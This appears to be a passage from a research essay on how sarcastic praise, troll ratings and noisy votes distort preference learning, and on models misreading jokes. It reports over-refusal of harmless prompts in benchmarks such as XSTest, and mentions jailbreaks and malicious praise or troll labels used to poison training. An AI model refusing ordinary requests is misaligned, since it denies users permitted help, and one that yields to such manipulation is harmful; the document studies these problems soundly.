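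That worked partly because the form of the advice revealed what the speaker had in mind. "Great job" looks the same from a sarcastic user and a sincere one, so the system would have to learn about the user from other occasions. Suppose half of users praise failures ironically 15% of the time and the other half do so 1% of the time. If the chatbot empties a new user's folder and the user writes "great job", it should put the chance that the user is pleased at 28%. If the same user had earlier written "great job" about a program that plainly crashed, there would be a 94% chance that they belong to the more sarcastic half, and the chance that they are pleased about the folder would fall to 18%.

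## Ironic and prankish ratings in preference learning

If the user with the empty folder presses a thumbs-up button instead of writing "great job", the developer has no words to interpret. The same problem arises when somebody comparing two responses laughs at the one that deletes everything and picks it for that reason. Both votes look sincere in the record. The simplest way to estimate the damage is to treat a joking vote as a reversed one.

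### What reversed votes do to the reward

Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer response A to response B, and that each vote has a probability $e$, the flip rate, of pointing the opposite way from what the person meant. Votes for A then come from people who prefer A and vote sincerely, and from people who prefer B and don't. The recorded share is

$$(1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

If 90% of people prefer response A and 10% of ratings are flipped, 82% of the recorded ratings favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so the inferred gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. The response that most people prefer keeps its majority if the flip rate is the same for every pair and below one half.

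Large gaps shrink more than small ones. If 99% of people prefer A, a 10% flip rate cuts the gap from 4.60 to 2.11. The recorded share can't exceed 90%, however strong the preference. A reward model trained on these votes would rank an emptied folder below a tidy one but underestimate how much worse it is.

Apart from this shrinkage, random flips mostly increase the amount of data needed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves, for a simplified model, that a method that knows the flip rate $e$ has an error bound proportional to $1/(1-2e)$. The bound also falls with the square root of the number of votes, so keeping it constant takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many votes as with no flips, which is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%.

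Reversed votes make a model worse if the developer can't collect more votes. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model to fit the votes without a separate reward model. When 10%, 20% and 30% of the votes were reversed at random, the resulting models beat one trained on the original votes in 46%, 42% and 35% of comparisons.

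The factor $(1-2e)^2$ is the same for flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9. A rater known to invert nine votes in ten is therefore as informative as one who inverts one in ten, because the developer can reverse the first rater's votes. A rater who inverts half of them is useless, because the recorded share is then 50% whatever people prefer.

The developer has to know whether a rater is sincere or joking. Luo and colleagues point out that reversing every inferred preference and swapping which votes count as reliable would fit the votes equally well. If two groups of raters always disagree, the developer can't tell from the votes alone which group is joking. The developer needs other evidence or an assumption, such as that most people are sincere.

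### Jokes that cluster on bad answers

Joke votes probably cluster on certain comparisons. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 votes are jokes that reverse the voter's real preference. Spread evenly, they affect 3% of votes on any kind of comparison and do little harm. But if they all fall on the 500 comparisons in which one response deletes everything, they reverse 60% of the votes there. Even if 95% of people prefer the other response, it gets only 41% of the recorded votes, and the reward model learns to favour deletion.

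Clustered joke ratings can do harm even when they are a minority everywhere. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", information that affects a vote but never reaches the reward model, such as whether the rater was joking. They proved that, with enough votes on randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks each response by its average share of the vote against all the others, which voting theorists call a Borda count.

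In a hypothetical example, a model asked to tidy a folder can tidy it, refuse, or delete everything in it. Sincere raters prefer tidying to either alternative 95% of the time, and prefer refusing to deleting 70% of the time. The table shows how often raters prefer each response, averaged over its comparisons with the other two.

| | No flips | 25% of all votes flipped | 25% flipped, only where deleting is an option |
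|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 95.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Refuse | 37.5% | 43.8% | 32.5% |
| Delete | 17.5% | 33.8% | 33.8% |

Flipping a quarter of all votes doesn't change the ranking of tidying, refusing and deleting the files. Flipping a quarter of the votes only in comparisons that include deleting ranks it above refusing, although 60% of the recorded votes between those two still favour refusing. This happens because deleting also gains joke votes against tidying, while refusing doesn't. A chatbot trained on this reward would still prefer to tidy, but if it couldn't, it would have a slight incentive to delete the files rather than refuse.

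Luo and colleagues found a similar difference in simulations that measured how far the learned preference pointed in the wrong direction. With correct votes, the error was about 0.15. Randomly flipping votes raised it to 0.38 under ordinary DPO, and flipping votes based on a feature of the responses raised it to 0.59. The best of the seven methods they compared reduced the 0.59 error only to 0.57.

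*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in preference data usually depend on the example, since people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 39% of the human votes in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. This noise includes ambiguity and honest mistakes, so the figure is not an estimate of how many votes are jokes.

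### What the troll studies found

The most relevant experiments on insincere ratings concern trolls, people who deliberately mislead a system. In 2022, Meta put a chatbot on a public website and let users like or dislike its messages. For *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had paid workers judge some of the same messages, and the workers disagreed with 30% of the users' likes and 21% of their dislikes.

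These figures aren't flip rates, because three workers judged each message and a single dislike counted as a dislike. If each worker independently objected to just 11% of the messages that users had liked, at least one of the three would object to about 30% of them. Honest differences in taste could therefore explain all the disagreement over likes. Shuster and colleagues left the question of whether trolls were involved to later work.

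In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated the trolls in order to know which labels were wrong. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from offensive ones. Each training set had 200 real messages, divided among users with about ten each, and in most tests half the users were trolls.

Some methods assessed each example separately. They trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the remaining labels, and treated a label as suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. Other methods also took into account how often the user's labels disagreed with the predictions. The table shows the final model's error rate, and random guessing would give 50%.

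| | No trolls | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only disguised abuse, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the data | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 18% | 29% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Blend labels with predictions | 4% | 24% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
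| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Score example and user together | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Remove trolls perfectly | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The best method that considered users had an error rate of 12% against trolls who reversed most labels, compared with 19% for the best method that judged each example separately. Removing whole users wasn't enough by itself, partly because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels.

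The last column most resembles ironic praise, since the trolls approve of exactly the worst material. No method improved on using all the data, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because nobody in the training data had labelled this kind of message correctly. A chatbot that deletes folders would presumably also receive sincere complaints, so ironic votes may be easier to handle than this result implies.

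In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) tried to use the trolls' labels instead of removing them. In his simulations, five users from a pool of 50 labelled each message. Latent class analysis, a statistical method, sorted the messages into two groups using only the pattern of labels, and estimated how often each user called the messages in each group safe. Ilagan then assumed that the larger group was the safe one.

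The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. A majority vote would get nearly every label wrong. When the trolls labelled at random instead, the method did poorly and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. The flip formula predicts both results, because consistently reversed labels still carry information that random labels lack. The method determines which group to believe by assuming that most messages are safe.

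The method needs several people to rate the same message, which raises privacy problems if the messages come from users' own chats. It also requires a lot of work from each person, since users in the simulation labelled about 20 messages each.

### Why an ironist is different from a troll

Ironists and trolls may vote in different patterns, because an ironist expects to be understood while a troll wants the system to learn the wrong thing. A dedicated troll likes bad answers and dislikes good ones, so a developer can recover useful ratings by reversing the votes. An ironist may like good answers sincerely and terrible ones ironically. If an ironist likes 90% of each, those likes contain no information about quality, and reversing them doesn't help.

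An ironist, on the other hand, has no reason to hide the joke. Somebody who gave a sarcastic thumbs-up will probably explain it if asked, whereas a troll may lie. Irony is also hard to convey with a button, which has no tone of voice and often no visible audience. Ironic votes may therefore be much rarer than ironic remarks, but none of these studies measured how often people cast them.

Votes can also mislead without irony or malice. A rater may honestly pick the funniest response when the developer wanted the most useful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the final model. For instance, someone who wants shorter answers in general might vote against a long one even when it is better.

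### Training methods that allow for flips

One way to handle noisy votes is to build a flip rate into the training error. Let $L$ be the usual DPO error if the recorded vote is right, and $L'$ the error if it is backwards. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, uses a weighted average, $(1-e)L + eL'$. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust version, rDPO, uses

$$\frac{(1-e)L - eL'}{1-2e}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the rDPO loss is $1.125L - 0.125L'$, where $L$ is the loss on the recorded vote and $L'$ is the loss with that vote reversed. If one vote in ten really is reversed, this equals, on average, the loss that sincere votes would have given. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with randomly flipped votes, rDPO won an average of 45% of comparisons against a model trained on the original votes, compared with 41% for ordinary DPO and 37% for cDPO.

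A single flip rate works less well when flips depend on the example. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of flip using features of the responses, such as length. They checked how often a small trained model scored the better of two responses higher. With 40% of the votes flipped, ordinary DPO was right 52% of the time and rDPO 48%, both close to guessing. Xu and colleagues' method, which estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison, was right 71% of the time.

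Their method puts its estimated flip rate, $e$, into the same formula, $e + (1-2e)p$. A comparison with an estimated rate of one half has no effect on training. If the rate is higher, training reverses the comparison unless the model's own judgement contradicts the reversal. The test somewhat favoured this approach, because the simulated flips came from the same kind of statistical model that the method fits. To predict jokes, a developer would need features that jokes depend on, such as whether the task visibly failed, and length probably wouldn't be enough.

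The damage to the text that models write is less consistent. When 40% of the votes were flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate against the model it started from fell from 67% to 64% on one dataset and from 87% to 27% on another.

Luo and colleagues' method trains on all the votes, gives less weight to those that conflict strongly with the trained model, and repeats the process, so it doesn't need features that predict which votes are flipped. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes other methods that discard conflicting votes or treat them as rare outliers. With 10% to 30% of votes flipped at random, Luo and colleagues' models won 53% to 55% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on the original votes. They also won 53% without added flips, so much of the advantage may not come from correcting flipped votes.

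The method caught about 30% of the reversed votes and also reduced the weight of 11% to 13% of the others. At best, half the votes it flagged were really reversed. Some of this is unavoidable because a surprising vote may simply reflect an unusual preference. If a share $p$ of people prefer the response that lost the vote, the chance that the vote was a flip is

$$\frac{ep}{ep + (1-e)(1-p)}$$

Suppose raters flip 2% of their votes as a joke, choosing the response they like less. If 90% of people prefer one response, a vote for the other has only a 16% chance of being a flip. If 99.3% prefer it, the chance rises to 74%. A developer can therefore identify individual jokes only where almost everyone agrees on which response is better.

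An emptied folder may well be such a case, but the model must already have learned that. If joke votes have trained it to predict that people like deletions, it will treat the sincere votes as suspect. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that even a minority of flips can cause this problem when the flips depend on the content. Their method starts from the result of ordinary DPO and may fail to correct that result if it is badly wrong.

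### Estimating how reliable each user is

A developer can learn more by looking at many votes from the same person. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one response from a strong model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users pick the strong model's response with probability $\mu$, then a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

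An attentiveness of 1 means the user always judges carefully, and 0 means they choose at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) similarly describes paid annotators as judging each comparison either carefully or at random. This is the flip formula with $\eta = 1-2e$.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons, and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. Training on their votes raised the final model's win rate by one to six percentage points over training on everyone's. When both responses came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because careful and careless users then choose each side equally often.

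The method allows attentiveness only between 0 and 1. A user who inverts nine votes in ten would need an attentiveness of −0.8, so the method would class them as careless and drop votes that could have been reversed. Allowing negative values should fix this, but occasional jokers would still be hard to spot. If attentive users pick the strong model 98% of the time, they pick the weak one about once in 50 comparisons. A user who jokes 5% of the time picks it three or four times in 50, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

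Averaging each user's reliability can also hide the jokes that matter most. Someone who rates 48 ordinary answers sincerely and gives two disastrous answers a sarcastic thumbs-up is 96% reliable overall, but completely unreliable on the disastrous ones. Estimating reliability separately for good and bad answers would be better. Most users would have rated too few bad answers to give a useful figure, so the developer could combine their votes with those of similar users.

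*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses several people's votes on the same comparison to estimate each person's reliability and the true preference together, then gives the more reliable votes more influence in training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests checking whether raters answer consistently at different times, with different wording, and with the options in a different order. This might catch a rater who gave a joke answer once, but one who repeated it every time would pass.

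All these methods can misclassify unusual preferences as unreliable. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and don't want to read about grants for low-income students, so training on their votes makes it mention the grants less. If the developer also gave less weight to people who often disagree with the majority, the students who need the grants would have even less influence.

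Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something outside the data affects the votes. Their method detected this in Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It could also flag a response that most people hate and some vote for as a joke, though somebody would still have to find out whether the minority was joking.

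### What to do with a doubtful vote

The developer should begin by asking people why they voted as they did, because the votes alone don't show this. BlenderBot 3 asked for a reason only after a thumbs-down, so it would not have asked about an ironic thumbs-up. A chatbot could ask "Did you get what you wanted?" when a thumbs-up follows an apparent failure. It should also ask a random sample of other users, to check whether ordinary votes are as sincere as they seem.

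Even a modest number of answers would help. If 60 of 200 people who gave a deletion a thumbs-up say they were joking, an estimated 30% of such votes are jokes, give or take about six percentage points. People who reply may differ from those who ignore the question, and some trolls will lie, but their answers are still much better evidence than a guess.

The developer can next estimate the reliability of each user who has voted often enough, and check the estimates against the answers to these questions. The developer can then reduce the weight of doubtful votes by including each vote's estimated flip rate in the training formula. When the model has no preference between two responses, a vote with a 30% chance of being flipped has only 40% of the effect of a fully trusted vote.

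Discarding votes should come last. In Ju and colleagues' tests, removing suspicious examples or users slightly raised the error rate when there were no trolls. Even removing every troll who reversed 80% of their labels left an error rate of 8%, twice the rate with only sincere users, because the model had less data to learn from. Discarding every thumbs-up that follows a deletion would also leave only the complaints, so the reward model would never learn that someone about to sell a laptop may want an empty folder.

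## Reading praise and complaint in users' own words

Few users rate the answers they get. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of messages from 372 Google programmers to an internal coding assistant and found ratings on only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. Around 8% of the messages, however, seemed to show what the programmer thought of the previous answer, as in "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" A company that can extract this implicit feedback gets 13 times as much feedback as it does from ratings, but its software has to recognise sarcasm to avoid counting "Great job, you deleted my files" as praise.

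### From a reply to a training signal

A language model reads each user message that follows an answer and labels it as praise, a complaint or neither. The software attaches the label to the answer. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the praised answers and, in some versions, less likely to give those that drew complaints.

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides complaints into four kinds: repeating the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for clarification. Praise has a single category, because readers can usually recognise it "at the vocabulary level" from words like "great" and "thanks". Ironic praise uses the same words, so vocabulary alone doesn't distinguish it from sincere praise.

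Researchers had a model extract about 174,000 pieces of feedback from a million public conversations, then fine-tuned three small models on some 8,400 praised answers. GPT-4 preferred the largest fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's 78% of the time, but the figure was 75% for a model trained on randomly chosen chats. With two other automatic judges, the gaps between praised and random training were four and six points. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on any chats, and selecting the praised answers added only a little.

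Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested the idea in a game. A person sees ten abstract shapes and describes a few of them for a model to select, usually over several turns. The person's replies, such as "good" or "deselect the last one", show how the model is doing. After each round of games, a copy of the original model labelled these replies, and the researchers retrained the player on the results. Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers brought back the untrained player at the end, it won only 33%, so people hadn't simply become better at giving descriptions.

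According to the labelling prompt, negative feedback often includes "no", "not", "undo" and "don't", while positive feedback often includes "good", "yes", "correct" and "okay", or the user moves on to the next stage. Suppose the model selects the wrong shapes and the user writes, "Great, perfect." The reply contains none of the negative words and closely resembles the positive ones. The labelling model receives only text, so it can't check the shapes. It would probably label the reply as positive, and the wrong selection would become a training example.

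Chen and colleagues regard it as an advantage that a reader can judge such replies with little understanding of the task. They are right about sincere feedback, and their results show how much this approach can achieve. But a reader can often recognise irony only by knowing that the task went badly.

More than 90% of the positive labels were correct, although this figure also counts a label as correct if human annotators thought the reply was neutral. The game probably contained little irony, because the players were paid workers with at most 20 turns to finish and had little reason to use one for sarcasm. The annotators also had to infer satisfaction from the players' replies, so any irony they missed wouldn't appear as an error.

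Google's system has a similar weakness. Its prompt mentions sarcasm only in the definition of "extremely negative" text, and the model sees the user's message without the answer that came before it. When Nam and colleagues checked the labels by hand, they agreed with 85% of the negative ones but only 69% of the positive ones. Their guidelines gave "Great!" as an example of satisfaction and called for reading the rest of the conversation only if a message was ambiguous. A sarcastic "Great!" after the assistant has deleted a folder could therefore be counted as satisfaction, because the message doesn't look ambiguous on its own.

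The guidelines also treat an apology in the assistant's next answer as a sign that the user was unhappy. That helps only if the assistant understood the sarcasm. If it replied "Glad I could help!", an annotator looking for such clues would find a false sign that the user was pleased.

Some systems only match words. According to Futurism's *Rage Counter*, leaked source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, contained a search for swear words and phrases such as "this sucks". It recorded a match as negative for the company's analytics but didn't change how the tool behaved. A list like that would miss ironic praise.

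*AgentPulse* (2026), a system that scores public posts about AI agents, checks for sarcasm with 24 text patterns, including "/s" and words like "brilliant" followed later by "not" or "never". If a post's sarcasm score exceeds 0.30, the system reverses the post's sentiment. The folder remark fits neither pattern, while "Brilliant, it never crashes" fits the second and might count as a complaint. If the score were a true probability, the threshold should be at least 0.50.

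### When the worse answer gets more praise

Suppose a chatbot gives a disastrous answer to 100 people and a mediocre answer to another 100. The disaster draws 55 plain complaints and 45 ironic compliments. The mediocre answer draws 60 complaints and 40 sincere compliments. If praise counts as +1 and a complaint as −1, a program that takes everyone literally gives the disaster an average score of

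$$\frac{45 - 55}{100} = -0.10$$

and the mediocre answer a score of

$$\frac{40 - 60}{100} = -0.20$$

A program that takes the compliments literally ranks the disastrous answer above the mediocre one. A program that recognised the irony would give the disastrous answer −1.00 and leave the mediocre one at −0.20. The numbers are invented, but to cause this mistake, the disastrous answer only has to get more ironic compliments than the mediocre answer gets sincere ones. That can happen even if most people who got the disastrous answer weren't being ironic.

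Other scoring rules can make this worse. In one of their methods, Chen and colleagues gave an answer a reward $R$ of 1 for praise, 0 for a neutral reply and −0.1 for a complaint. They then adjusted the network in the direction of

$$R\,\nabla \log P(a \mid x)$$

which makes answer $a$ more probable in conversation $x$ if $R$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Before any other adjustments, one ironic compliment cancels out ten complaints. The method that won the most games ignored complaints altogether and trained only on praised selections. That makes sense in a game with many possible moves, because learning that one move is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. But it also means that no number of complaints can outweigh an ironic compliment.

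| Scoring rule | Disastrous answer | Mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| Praise +1, complaint −1 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Praise +1, complaint −0.1 | +0.395 | +0.34 |
| Train on praised answers only | 45 examples | 40 examples |
| Praise +1, complaint −1, irony understood | −1.00 | −0.20 |

Even a modest ability to recognise irony would correct the order here. Let $k$ be the share of ironic compliments that a system catches and counts as complaints, and $f$ the share of sincere compliments that it wrongly treats the same way. The mediocre answer comes out ahead under all three literal rules if

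$$45(1-k) < 40(1-f)$$

A system that never mistakes sincere praise for irony has to catch just over a ninth of the ironic praise to rank the mediocre answer above the disaster. A system that discards both kinds of praise at the same rate leaves the disaster ahead, unless it discards all praise. One that catches 80% of the ironic praise and wrongly discards 10% of the sincere praise would leave the disaster with 9 compliments and the mediocre answer with 36. That is a large improvement, but if the developer trains only on praised answers, the training set still contains nine examples of the disaster.

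Even a little irony could distort the count of praise in the Google data, because complaints are so much more common. The model labelled about 7% of the programmers' messages negative and only about 1% positive, or roughly 2,500 messages against 360. If one in 20 unhappy messages was ironic praise that the model took literally, about 130 of the 360 positive messages, or more than a third, would really be complaints. If the rate were one in 100, the share would be about 7%. Nobody knows the true rate.

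### Sincere praise for bad answers

Even with a perfect sarcasm detector, praise wouldn't be a safe training signal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback in two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people compare models, and WildChat, from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two annotators classifying messages as praise, complaint or neither reached an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect, so people can do this fairly consistently.

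GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels only 55% of the time. It had particular trouble with praise. Just 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise, and it found 32% of the actual praise. With an older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2024 study, only 30% of all labels were correct, but 70% of the praise labels were. So the poor result on praise may be partly due to the new prompt. Newer models would probably do better with either prompt. A developer who plans to train on praised answers should check the accuracy of the praise labels separately, because a prompt can do better overall but worse on praise.

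Liu and colleagues then took larger samples from each collection, with 1,000 user requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 random ones, and scored them with a program that detects offensive language. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. The researchers read some of them and found users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were jailbreaks, attempts to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, in which the user praised the model to encourage it to go further.

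The difference was small, but the automatic labels make its exact size uncertain. If most messages in the praise group weren't praise, a real difference would tend to look smaller than it is. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality of the three groups, perhaps because users thanked the chatbot for handling difficult, well-specified tasks. A developer who works only with ordinary users might therefore see fewer jailbreaks among the praise, though WildChat had the same slight excess of toxicity.

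A user who writes "Great job!" after getting instructions for a harmful act may be sincere. Relabelling the praise as negative because it looks suspicious would help in this case, but for the wrong reason. The developer needs to judge the chatbot's answer as well as the user's reply. Chen and colleagues also warn that a malicious user could teach a chatbot harmful behaviour by praising it.

Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues used KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. On a set of difficult questions, one small model, Vicuna-7B, fell from 26.0 points to 21.3 after training on the LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with the WildChat feedback. Another, Mistral-7B, hardly changed with LMSYS but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat. These results don't show how much praise, mislabelled messages or the training method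 each contributed to the poor scores.

### Whether complaints help

A model can also use a complaint to work out what to fix. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or from scratch. A reward model rated the version informed by the complaint better only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat, even when it was given the complaint, so the feedback seemed to add very little.

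Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the problem lay in the judging. They took 1,000 pieces of real feedback and had two models revise the answers with and without it. Another model then checked whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. Feedback raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for the large model, Gemini-3-Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the small one, Qwen3-8B.

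They then took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a strong model judge which of the two revisions was better. For the large model's answers, the judge chose the fixed revision 34% of the time and the unfixed one 63% of the time. For the small model's answers, it chose the fixed revision 54% of the time. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, and the researchers suspect that the judge favours polished answers and misses errors that are hard for it to detect.

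The exact figures understate the evidence for the first half of this argument and overstate it for the second. On the real conversations, the automatic check for fixed problems agreed poorly with human annotators, at only 0.24 on the same agreement scale. Some answers it classed as fixed may not have been, and the judge would have been right to reject those. In a cleaner test, which used good answers with planted errors, the check agreed with people at 0.81. Feedback still helped in that test, by about 9 points for the large model and 32 for the small one. The judge still made mistakes, but it chose the fixed answer 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. So it does overlook some corrections, though perhaps less often than the real conversations suggest.

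These results cover only complaints, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed positive feedback to study how models fix problems. Their extraction prompt defines positive feedback with examples such as "Great, thanks" and "That worked". If the extracting model took the folder remark literally, it would have classified the remark as praise. That mistake does no harm to a chatbot, but it would have removed a useful complaint from the study.

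The planted errors give an estimate of how useful such feedback is. The researchers tried feedback that explained how to fix the error, only identified it, or just said the answer was wrong. Identifying the error raised the share of fixes by about 6 points for the large model and 17 for the small one, compared with 3 and 10 for just saying "wrong". A model that understands the folder remark gets feedback that identifies the error, because "you deleted my files" is literally true and describes the problem, whereas "Great, perfect" conveys at most that something was wrong.

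An unreliable judge is also a problem when users give praise. A developer might try to catch ironic compliments by having a strong model check whether the praised answer was good, but a model that overlooks subtle errors may conclude that the praise was deserved. An emptied folder should be easier to catch, provided the model sees a record of what happened to the files and not just the chatbot's positive summary.

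### How to measure the effect of irony

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted ironic praise separately. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement in *ParaS2S*, where they recorded the same sentences in contrasting tones and scored voice assistants' spoken replies from 1 to 5. One of the sentences, "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!", calls for thanks if the speaker is sincere, but for an apology and a question about what was missing if the speaker is sarcastic.

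A simple system that transcribed the words and ignored the tone scored 3.0 on the sarcasm items, the score an assistant gets if it handles one version perfectly and the other terribly. Seven existing voice models scored between 2.7 and 3.3, so most apparently made little use of tone. After Yang and colleagues trained one of them to respond to tone, its score rose from 2.7 to 4.5, so the ability can evidently be learned, at least for artificial speech like that used in the training. A text chatbot has no tone of voice to go on. The study measured how the assistants replied and didn't test what a model would learn if it treated the sarcastic compliments as praise.

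Measuring that requires knowing what users really thought. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 824 messages from conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such an answer. They tested how well models could pick out these messages, using a score that averages precision over different levels of recall. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 33%.

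Many users evidently don't reveal their dissatisfaction in their next message, or not in a way that these models can detect. Showing GPT-5.1 the chatbot's previous answer as well lowered its score to about 20%, perhaps because it wrongly classified ordinary changes of subject as displeasure. The dataset is small and wasn't designed to test irony, which depends more on context than most complaints do. But the result is a reason to test whether context helps a particular labelling model before relying on it.

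In a suitable experiment, several hundred participants could spend 20 minutes creating files in a test folder and then ask a chatbot to tidy it. They would believe that a bonus depended on the files, so they would have something to lose. The chatbot would do the job well for some, do it poorly for others, and delete all the files for the rest. Participants could reply however they liked. The researchers would wait until the end to ask them to review their replies and mark whether they had been satisfied and whether they had meant any praise ironically, since asking earlier might change how they wrote. The researchers would also explain the deception and pay everyone the full bonus.

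The researchers would first measure how often people praise the chatbot ironically after it fails. If 1,000 participants lost their files and 5% praised the chatbot ironically, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The researchers would then have several models label the replies alone, with the chatbot's answer, and with a record of what happened to the files. For each version, they would report how much ironic praise each model labelled as sincere and how much sincere praise it labelled as a complaint. Fifty ironic compliments would give only a rough estimate of the share mislabelled as sincere, so the researchers might need to recruit more people or combine several kinds of task.

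To measure how irony affects training, the researchers could train one copy of a chatbot on the automatic labels and another on the same labels with only the ironic praise corrected. All other labelling mistakes would stay in both sets, and extra sincere examples would keep the sets the same size. A third copy, trained on the participants' own judgements, would show how much damage the other mistakes do. The researchers would then give all three copies new folders to tidy and count how often each one deletes everything, repeating the training several times to allow for chance. If the first two copies did equally well, they could add more ironic praise to the first set until the results differed, which would show roughly how much irony a developer can safely ignore.

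## Deciding whether an instruction is meant seriously

A user who has lost a folder might say, "Wonderful. Delete the backups too, why don't you." If the chatbot deletes them, it has mistaken a joke for an instruction. A milder version of this error is to answer a joke seriously, for example by explaining the rules on electronic waste to someone who threatens to throw their laptop into the sea.

The opposite error is to treat a sincere message as a joke. For example, somebody writes, "Haha, maybe I'll just stop taking my insulin, it costs more than my rent," and the chatbot replies with a joke about landlords, even though the person may really be about to stop.

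A chatbot can ask the user whether an instruction is serious, unlike a program sorting last month's feedback, which has to guess what people meant. But the chatbot can also ask too often.

### Harmless words that sound dangerous

One well-studied form of the solemn error is refusing a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but contains the words "kill a python". When developers strengthen a model's safety training to make it refuse more harmful requests, the model may also refuse more harmless ones like this.

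*XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe prompts for measuring how often models refuse harmless requests, and attributed these refusals to lexical overfitting, models' overreaction to particular words and phrases. One configuration of Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon, smash a ball or hammer in a tack. Another configuration's replies called these questions "not meaningful" and didn't answer them. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, affected how cautious the models were but didn't reliably make them safe without also making them refuse too much.

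*XSTest* has only 250 safe prompts, written by hand, while a later collection, OR-Bench, has 80,000. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. It describes the classic tests of this kind as close to saturated, meaning that current models get almost everything right. About 5,900 of the prompts were harmless. The researchers repeated every refused prompt outside the harmful group four times, and the number of repeats implies that the models refused at most 13% of the harmless prompts on average. The true figure could be much lower, since some of the repeated prompts may have been borderline. The 13% figure also excludes requests blocked by a provider's separate filter, which would look like refusals to a user.

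Smaller models may still have trouble. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) examines small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, and reports that they refuse more when the prompt places them in a legal setting. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which models refused more often when the user said they had authorisation. If a phrase meant to show that a request is legitimate can make refusal more likely, "just kidding" might do the same, so a developer should test its effect before relying on it.

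None of the requests quoted from these tests is a joke. "Kill a process" is ordinary technical vocabulary that a model can learn as a phrase. In "I'll kill my brother if he touches my files again", "kill" has its usual meaning, and the reader has to know that people say this sort of thing about their brothers without meaning it. A model could get a nearly perfect score on *XSTest* and still answer that remark with a lecture about violence.

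### What developers ask of their models

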